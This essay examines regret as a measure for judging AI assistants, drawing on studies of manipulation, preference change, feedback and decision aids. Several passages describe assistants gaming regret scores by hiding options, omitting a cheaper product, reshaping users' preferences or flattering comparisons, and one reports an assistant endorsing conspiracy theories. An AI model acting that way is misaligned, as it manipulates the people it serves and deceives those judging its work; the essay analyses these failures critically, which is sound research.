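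Signs that people had adopted false beliefs were more common, at 0.048%. These beliefs included elaborate conspiracy theories that the assistant had endorsed, and some people ended relationships or lost money because of them. Yet most people still professed these beliefs and expressed no regret. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with signs of adopted false beliefs received more approval than average, while those with signs of regretted actions received less. Scoring an assistant only on expressed regret would therefore penalize it for a clumsy message to an ex-partner but mostly fail to penalize it for encouraging a delusion.

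These figures also have no baseline. People send messages they regret without any help, and we can't tell from the study whether those who deferred to the assistant sent such messages more often than they would have alone. "It wasn't me" is a more specific complaint than ordinary regret because it suggests the words were someone else's. But a person whose preferences change with their mood might say the same about a message they wrote themselves the night before.

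### When does an assistant override someone's preferences?

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) uses regret to define manipulation. If people buy a product after seeing a manipulative advert, a naive system will infer that they like the product. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest asking instead how well the new behaviour serves people's real preferences. On their definition, an assistant overrides a person's preferences when it puts the person in a situation where their behaviour leads to high regret, as measured by those preferences.

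This captures something important about manipulation, but it also implies, awkwardly, that an assistant can override someone's preferences by failing to make them perfectly rational. Suppose a person who makes ordinary mistakes gets 6 out of a possible 10 when left alone, and 3 after seeing the advert. The advert leaves a regret of 7, but doing nothing still leaves a regret of 4. If 4 is high enough, doing nothing also counts as overriding the person's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, writing that there is "no natural zero or default".

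We could set the zero at what the person would have done alone. Doing nothing would then score zero and the advert would score 3 worse, which fits the ordinary meaning of "override" better. This works less well if earlier manipulation has shaped what the person does alone. An assistant that left a gambling addict to keep gambling would score zero, although most people would expect it to try to help. Armstrong and Mindermann are right that no choice of zero follows from the mathematics, but some choices suit the question of manipulation better than others.

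The definition also assumes we know the person's real preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any behaviour is compatible with any preferences, given a suitable account of the person's mistakes. An advertiser could therefore always claim that customers wanted the product all along, and we could never refute this from their behaviour alone. We would also need some assumption about what mistakes people make.

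Regret also doesn't depend on how a person came to have an option. If an assistant secretly enrols the student in physics, her measured regret is the same as if she had chosen physics herself. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their definition leaves out ideas like self-determination, an omission that matters in cases like this. When several options tie on regret, letting the person choose is one of the few things an assistant can still get right.

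### Lowering the score without helping

An assistant rewarded for low regret could learn to reduce measured regret in ways that don't help the person. The simplest way is to remove options. If the assistant removes political science from the student's menu, physics beats every remaining option and she can choose it with no measured regret, even though all that has changed is that she lost a subject she preferred to physics.

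This could happen with Uğurel and Yabe's method. Their formula compares a suggestion with the best of all activities, but their recommender estimates regret using only the candidates it would have shown anyway. If it suggests a restaurant worth 7 and leaves one worth 10 out of the candidates, the estimated regret falls from 3 to zero, though the diner eats the same meal. An assistant might also fail to mention options that remain available. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, the assistant trained on simulated outcomes told a customer about a suitable dishwasher for $950 but didn't mention a suitable one for $770.

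An assistant can also lower the score by changing what the person wants. Suppose that if the assistant leaves someone alone, they will reach 40 out of 100 by their current preferences, the most they can achieve. If it instead gives them new preferences that are easy to satisfy completely, they will reach only 39.5 by the old ones. The assistant is 99% sure that the old preferences are what count, and gives a 1% chance to the view that whatever the person ends up wanting counts instead.

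| | Regret if the old preferences count (99%) | Regret if the resulting preferences count (1%) | Expected regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the person alone | 0 | 60 | 0.60 |
| Change their tastes | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |

The assistant expects less regret if it changes the person's tastes, even though it is almost certain that it shouldn't change them. These numbers illustrate an argument by Armstrong and Mindermann, who add that the incentive is greater when the person isn't fully rational, because the assistant could then gain just by taking over the person's decisions.

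We can prevent the first trick fairly simply by calculating regret over every option the person had before the assistant acted, and having someone else list those options. The assistant could still shorten a menu when that helps, for example by hiding snacks from a user who asks it to, but it would get no credit for the missing options. We should also count the occasions when it stays silent, since otherwise it could lower its average regret by helping only with easy decisions.

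Changes in taste are harder to guard against. If we judge an assistant only by the preferences people have at the start, it gets no credit for making those people easier to please. But Carroll and colleagues show that this can still reward harmful influence. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate living as one. An assistant that served only his present preferences would push him into that life and keep him there. Judging only by the final preferences is worse, because it gives the assistant a strong reason to change them.

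Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards of this kind and find problems with all of them. The most cautious requires the assistant to do at least as well as having no assistant, by every set of preferences the person could come to have. If *V<sub>θ</sub>(π)* is the expected value of the assistant's policy π under preferences θ, the condition is

$$V_\theta(\pi) \ge V_\theta(\pi_{\text{none}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

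where π<sub>none</sub> is the policy of doing nothing. This protects Bob from the conspiracy theories and the would-be poet from a life he would hate. It still allows some influence, such as teaching that a person would value both before and after.

But when a person's preferences conflict, doing nothing may be the only policy the rule allows. Suppose the office worker would stay late every day without an assistant. Suggesting that they leave at six would raise their rating at home from 0 to 7 but lower their rating at work from 10 to 6, so the rule forbids it. For the same reason, it forbids suggesting that they go home early. If the worker already left at six or went home early, the assistant still couldn't suggest either of the other two options.

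A less strict rule could allow limited losses, such as up to 4 points in either setting. The assistant could then suggest that someone who stays late leave at six, but not that they go home early, which would lose them 6 points at work. The worker could set these limits in advance, but they would have to do it either at work or at home, and might well choose different limits in each.

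## Does knowing about forgone options change felt regret?

An assistant can change how much regret people feel without changing what they get, because felt regret depends on what people know or imagine about the options they didn't take. Suppose an assistant books a hotel for a traveller, who has a pleasant week and comes home content. The assistant could then send any of these messages:

- "The guesthouse by the harbour also had a room." The traveller learns that a forgone option existed.
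- "The guesthouse was quieter than your hotel, and its guests got a free boat trip." The traveller learns what the forgone option would have led to.
- "Most people who booked that week paid more than you did." The traveller gets a standard for judging how the choice went.

The message about prices describes other people's choices, not the traveller's own forgone options, but it can change felt regret too.

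### Seeing what the other gamble paid

Camille, Coricelli and colleagues (2004), in *The Involvement of the Orbitofrontal Cortex in the Experience of Regret*, tested how people feel when they learn a forgone outcome. Eighteen healthy people repeatedly chose between two wheels of fortune on a screen. Each wheel had two possible results, which could be gains or losses of 50 or 200 French francs, and the size of its sectors showed the chances. In some rounds participants saw only the result of the wheel they chose, and in others they also saw the result of the wheel they had turned down. They then rated their feelings from −50 (extremely sad) to 50 (extremely happy).

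People who lost 50 felt very bad if the wheel they hadn't chosen had won 200, but roughly neutral if it had lost 200. Even a win of 50 could make them unhappy when the other wheel had won more. So learning a forgone outcome can increase regret or bring relief, depending on whether that outcome was better or worse than their own.

People also minded when their own wheel could have stopped on 200 and didn't, but less than when the other wheel won 200. Camille and colleagues call this milder feeling disappointment. They use "regret" only when people feel responsible because they could have chosen the winning wheel.

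Five other participants had damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the brain just above the eyes. They were happier when they won than when they lost, but the result on the other wheel didn't affect their ratings. The experimenter checked that they had noticed both results, so they knew what they had missed and apparently didn't regret it. Three patients with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes responded much as healthy people did.

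A missing effect in only five patients is weak evidence by itself, but the choice data also support it. Healthy participants tended to avoid wheels that they might regret, while the patients showed no reliable tendency to do so. The difference between the two groups' estimates is about 2.3 times its standard error, which would be fairly unlikely if the groups were really alike.

### When people imagine something too good

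People can compare their choice with a forgone option without an assistant prompting them. If nobody tells them how that option would have turned out, they can guess, and their guesses may be too favourable.

PsyPost's *New psychology research uncovers a hidden source of regret* (2022) describes experiments in which people played an employer choosing whom to hire. In one, with 157 participants, people overestimated the ability of the candidate they had rejected, and those with higher estimates felt more regret. In another, with 197 participants, the researchers gave half the best available estimate of the rejected candidate's ability, and this group felt less regret than the rest.

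One plausible reason is that a good interview partly reflects luck. Suppose two candidates score 80 and 78 when the average is 60, and half of any lead over the average is luck. The best estimates of their ability are then 70 and 69. The employer hires the first candidate, sees them perform at 70, and imagines that the second would have performed at 78. If an assistant tells the employer that the best estimate for the second candidate is 69, the employer has nothing to regret.

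Learning how other people did can also reduce regret. Martin (2008) reports on experiments by the psychologist Frenk van Harreveld and two colleagues, in which students who had made a bad decision felt less regret after learning that many others had done badly too. Seeing just one other student's result didn't help, and neither did imagining that others had done badly. An assistant could therefore console the traveller by reporting that most hotels in town were noisy that week, but probably not by asking them to imagine it.

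### Regret that people expect before they choose

All of these experiments concern regret after a choice, but people also try to predict their regret, and an assistant can influence that prediction by announcing what it will tell them later. Someone who turns down a gamble for a sure sum usually never learns what the gamble would have paid. If they know they will find out, the sure sum no longer protects them from regret.

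*Consequences of regret aversion* (1996) examines how expected feedback affects choices between simple gambles, and *Consequences of Regret Aversion-2* (Zeelenberg and Beattie, 1997) extends the work to investments and a bargaining game. Inman and Zeelenberg found a similar pattern among consumers. More consumers chose the riskier product when they expected to learn how it turned out, and fewer did when they expected to learn about the safer one. Risk aversion alone wouldn't produce this pattern, because expecting feedback on an option made it more attractive whether it was the riskier or the safer one.

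The regret theory of 1982 leaves this out, since its formula takes no account of what the person will find out.

The Dutch Postcode Lottery makes commercial use of the effect. Its winning number is a postcode, which covers a small area. Residents who didn't buy a ticket find out that they would have won, often because their neighbours won. People who don't play the ordinary State Lottery have no number, so they never learn whether they would have won. *Consequences of regret aversion in real life* compares the two lotteries in four studies, which included street interviews with 100 people and a survey of 200 players of each lottery. It concludes that the Postcode Lottery can make people expect regret, and that this may influence whether they play.

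People who expect to hate watching their neighbours celebrate a win may be expecting envy as well as regret. People who already play one lottery may also differ in many ways from people who play the other, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of feedback as a laboratory experiment can.

*Feedback-induced attitudinal changes in risk preferences* (Nasioulas, Potier and colleagues, 2026) reports seven such experiments with 540 people. In most of them, people chose between a sure number of points and a chance of winning more, in blocks of ten choices on the same problem. In half of the blocks, they saw results after each choice. Feedback made people take more risks. When the researchers announced at the start of a block that feedback was coming, people usually took more risks from the very first choice. They had not yet seen any results, so the expectation of feedback must have changed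 their choices.

Nasioulas and colleagues attribute the effect to curiosity when people expected to see only the result of their own choice, because choosing the gamble was the only way to find out what it would pay. Curiosity can't explain why the effect persisted when people saw both results whatever they chose, so the researchers propose anticipated regret for those blocks. They support this with their finding that the effect grew with the gamble's chance of winning and almost vanished when that chance was 10%.

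This fits poorly with the version of regret theory that gives big differences extra weight. Suppose a difference *d* counts as *d*^1.5, and the choice is between a 10% chance of 40 points and 4 points for certain. The possible gain of 36 contributes 0.1 × 216 = 21.6 in favour of the gamble, and the possible shortfall of 4 contributes 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 against it. For a 90% chance of 40 points against 36 for certain, the two figures swap. So expecting full feedback should make people keener on the long shot and less keen on the likely win, which is roughly the opposite of what happened. The results fit better with people choosing whichever option is more likely to turn out better. But Nasioulas and colleagues inferred regret from people's choices and didn't ask how they felt, so some other motive may explain those choices.

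### Why fewer options can be better

If people expect regret, they may want fewer options. Sarver (2008), in *Anticipating Regret*, models someone who chooses a menu, then picks an option from it, and only afterwards learns what she would have liked best. If she picks *p* from menu *A* and her tastes turn out to be *u*, her regret is

$$R(p, A, u) = K\Big[\max_{q \in A} u(q) - u(p)\Big]$$

The bracketed term is Savage's shortfall, and *K* is how much each unit of it hurts. She values a menu at the highest expected utility, net of regret, that she can get from it.

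Sarver's example is a diner who doesn't yet know whether she will be in the mood for beef or chicken, and the two moods are equally likely.

| | Utility in mood 1 | Utility in mood 2 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beef | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Chicken | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |

A restaurant that serves only beef is worth 3 to a diner. At a restaurant that also serves chicken, she still orders beef because it has the higher average. But half the time, chicken would have been better by 2, and she will wish she had ordered it. If she feels *K* units of regret for each unit she falls short, her expected regret is *K*, and the restaurant is worth 3 − *K*. Since she never orders the chicken, having it on the menu only adds regret. If *K* is above 0.5, she would prefer a restaurant that serves only chicken, which is worth 2.5.

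If an assistant could tell her before she orders which mood she will be in, that would be better than hiding the chicken, because she would choose the right dish every time, get 4 and regret nothing. Learning this only after dinner would not help her and would cause all of the regret.

The model doesn't cover regret about the choice of restaurant. By booking the restaurant that serves only beef, the diner avoids regret about the dish, but she knows that the other restaurant exists and may regret not going there. Sarver discusses an extension that includes this regret. The model also doesn't cover the student whose preferences cycle. One of its axioms requires transitive preferences over menus, and hers would cycle over three colleges that each taught a different one of her three subjects.

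The same arithmetic applies to larger menus, such as that of Liam, the software developer with the unfulfilled dream of a spaceship company. The forum post about him also describes John, a farmer whose life is worth 100 when his best option was worth 110, and Kim, a clerk with 150 out of a possible 200. Their measured regrets are 10 and 50, against 700 for Liam, although his life, at 300, is the best of the three. If we subtract *K* times regret, as Sarver does, Liam is better off than John only when *K* is below about 0.29, because above that the regret from his extra options outweighs their benefit.

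But Liam feels the 700 in regret only if he thinks about the spaceship company and believes he could have run it. Most people in his position couldn't have, and an assistant that told him so might spare him much of that regret. An assistant that sent him a daily profile of a successful founder would increase the regret he feels, although his measured regret would stay the same.

### People who pay to find out

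People sometimes seek this kind of information. *The Lure of Counterfactual Curiosity* reports experiments in which people pumped up a balloon on a screen. Each pump raised their prize, but they lost it if the balloon burst. After they had stopped and taken the money, they could find out how much more they might have won. Many were willing to pay for this, although it made them feel worse and did little to improve their later performance, and may even have harmed it. The first five experiments had only 150 participants in total, but a later preregistered experiment with 361 found the same pattern.

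Bogani and colleagues (2024) describe research on this curiosity as sparse but consistent. Greenburgh, writing for the British Psychological Society, points out that the balloon task is abstract and that we can't learn from it about regrets involving other people, but suggests that the same curiosity could worsen gambling problems.

People who look into options they turned down are not necessarily irrational. Someone who is unhappy with a new car may have seen only the brochure for the car they rejected, and they will feel better if they learn that the other car often breaks down. Looking is much less likely to console people in the balloon task, because a balloon that hasn't burst could usually have taken another pump. Still, people's willingness to look is poor evidence that they will be glad they did.

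### Telling patients about their options

A patient who picks one of three treatments has two forgone options to regret, but would have had none if the doctor had mentioned only one treatment. Cochrane's *Decision aids help people who are facing health treatment or screening decisions* describes pamphlets, videos and websites that set out the options and help patients think about which features matter most to them.

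*Assessing the Content and Effect of Web-Based Decision Aids* combines three trials with women who were considering breast reconstruction after a mastectomy. Women who used the aids scored 1.55 points lower on a regret scale, which normally runs from 0 to 100, than women who didn't. The 95% confidence interval runs from 6 points lower to 2.9 points higher, so the trials don't establish that the aids reduce regret, but they make a large increase unlikely.

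This result could reflect two effects that cancel out. Decision aids may give patients more options to regret not choosing, but also help them choose a treatment that suits them better. Either way, the result suggests that doctors need not avoid mentioning alternatives for fear of causing regret. It provides little evidence about information that patients receive after the operation, when it can no longer improve their choice.

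### When the advice comes from an AI

The source of advice can also affect regret, even when the advice is the same. Narechania, Endert and Sinha (2025), in *Guidance Source Matters*, asked 87 people to pick useful variables from an unfamiliar dataset for a business report. Most could ask for up to ten suggestions, seven relevant and three irrelevant. The researchers told some of these people that the suggestions came from an AI, some that they came from a human expert or a group of analysts, and the rest nothing about the source. Afterwards, everyone who could ask for suggestions rated how much they regretted relying on them, from 1 to 7. The median was 5 for the AI, 3.5 for the unnamed source, and 2 for both the expert and the group.

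Each group had only 17 or 18 people, and four in each never asked for a suggestion, so these medians could easily shift in a larger study. No one learned how the report would have turned out with other advice. People who believed they had an AI also checked its suggestions more and gave higher ratings to the value it added. They seem to have regretted using the help even though they found it useful.

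Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, asked 245 people to imagine being a new employee at a consulting firm. The employee gets help with a report from either an AI tool or a senior analyst, having noticed which of the two others at the firm usually ask. The client then complains about the report. These are the average regret scores, out of 5:

| What others at the firm usually do | Employee asked the AI | Employee asked the analyst |
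| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask the analyst | 4.32 | 3.19 |
| Ask the AI | 3.90 | 3.25 |

Choosing the AI rather than the analyst raised regret by 0.89 points on average, and going against the usual practice raised it by 0.25. The gap in regret between the AI and the analyst was smaller where most people used the AI, but it didn't disappear. Whether the employee had watched colleagues or a manager made no clear difference.

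The participants read about a choice that someone else had made for them, so their answers may be closer to predictions of regret than to the real thing. What interests me most is that the story never reveals what the other adviser would have produced. One participant who regretted using the AI wrote that a senior analyst might have given better and more personal guidance. Perhaps people who think this way would feel less regret if they learned that the analyst's report would have annoyed the client too. The hiring experiments suggest so, but Kornowicz and colleagues didn't test it. (An AI that wants good ratings has an obvious motive to tell people that a human would have done no better, so the information should come from elsewhere.)

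Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, offers another explanation. People may be more prone to regret when a choice goes badly and they can't justify it, as when they followed an AI whose reasoning they couldn't see. Koon suggests letting users direct the reasoning and explore what worries them, but doesn't test this experimentally. In Sarver's model, exploration can also increase regret, because a user who explores more options has more forgone options to regret.

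### Choosing the comparison when preferences cycle

When three options form a cycle, each beats one alternative and loses to the other. Suppose the student has enrolled in physics. She may feel relief if an assistant reminds her of philosophy, which she likes less, but regret if it reminds her of political science, which she likes more, even though both reminders are accurate and her choice is the same. This is an inference from the structure of her preferences and from experiments on people without known cycles. None of the studies described here tested it.

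For the gambler whose preferences cycle under regret theory, the pairwise margins also suggest how strong each reaction might be:

| Gamble she takes | Reminder that should bring relief | Reminder that should bring regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | C (margin 1.94) | B (0.46) |
| B | A (0.46) | C (0.09) |
| C | B (0.09) | A (1.94) |

These are reactions to hearing about a gamble before anyone knows what it pays. Once she learns the result, her cycle no longer matters, because she prefers more money to less. If state 1 obtains, A pays 18, B pays 8 and C pays 4, so she has nothing to regret if she took A. News that another gamble existed and news of what it paid can therefore affect her in opposite ways. She might regret passing over B when she takes A, then be delighted an hour later when she learns the result. The student's regret doesn't end this way, because her preferences cycle even though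 she knows how each subject would turn out.

People with ordinary rankings can have mixed reactions too. Someone who takes their second choice out of three will feel better when they think of the third and worse when they think of the first. But if they had taken their first choice, no accurate comparison of the options would give them a reason for regret. When preferences cycle, an assistant can always find one alternative that makes the person's choice look better and another that makes it look worse.

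To test this, researchers could first look for people whose preferences consistently cycle among, say, three products, by asking them to compare each pair at least twice on different days. Participants would choose one product to keep, because regret seems to depend on feeling responsible for the choice. The researchers would then randomly remind them of the product they like less than their own, the one they like more, both, or neither, and measure relief and regret. They could compare these participants with people who have ordinary rankings but ended up with their second choice, perhaps because the first had sold out, though this group might feel less responsible.

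Another group could be told that, whichever option they chose, they would have preferred a different one. This might console the student, because she would know that choosing political science would not have ended her longing, or it might just depress her.

Recruitment would be difficult. If 3% of people have a true cycle among the chosen options, the researchers would need to screen about 6,700 people to find 200. Screening about 1,100 might be enough if they used gambles designed to produce cycles, for which estimates run as high as 18%.

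### Should an assistant tell people what they missed?

One argument for telling people about forgone options is that regret helps them learn. Camille and colleagues' healthy participants earned an average of 297 when they saw the results of both wheels, but 69 when they saw only their own. The patients, who seemed to feel no regret, lost 110 overall. The researchers conclude that feeling responsible for a bad result helps people learn to choose better.

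Nasioulas and colleagues' larger experiments were less encouraging. Among the 255 people in the three main experiments with full feedback, the share of choices with the higher expected value fell by about two percentage points when feedback was on. Participants in both studies could already see the chances, so they could learn little of use from a forgone result. But if the traveller visits the same town every year, learning that the guesthouse is quieter is useful, even if it's painful.

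The other main argument is that hiding a forgone option to protect someone's feelings is disrespectful, because the assistant decides for them what they can bear to know. The assistant may also be protecting itself. If it overlooked a better and cheaper room, the traveller needs to know this to decide whether to trust it again, even if they never return to that town.

But some news hurts and has no use, and respecting someone doesn't require telling them every true thing that might upset them. Suppose a patient has had an irreversible operation, will never face a similar choice, and hasn't asked about the alternatives. It's hard to see what they would gain from hearing that another treatment would probably have gone better.

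I think that in many cases, whether an assistant should mention another option depends on timing. Before a choice, it should mention any option that might well change the decision. Afterwards, it should speak up if the person can still act on the information, like the shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study who learned that a purchase didn't meet their needs and could return it. It should also answer honestly if asked, and admit its own mistakes. Otherwise, it can usually say nothing.

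Asking people whether they want to know about forgone options can reveal that a better one existed. If the assistant asks, "Would you like to hear about a better hotel you could have had?", the traveller already knows that there was one. The assistant could ask before the traveller chooses, but the feedback experiments suggest that people choose differently when they expect to learn about the alternatives. It might be better to ask once, in general terms, well before any particular booking, although people might answer differently after a good holiday than after a bad one.

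The student's case is a problem even for the rule about news that people can still act on. If she can change subject each term for a small fee, and switches whenever she is reminded of a subject she prefers, she will go round the cycle like the stamp collector. After three terms she will be back in physics, having paid three fees.
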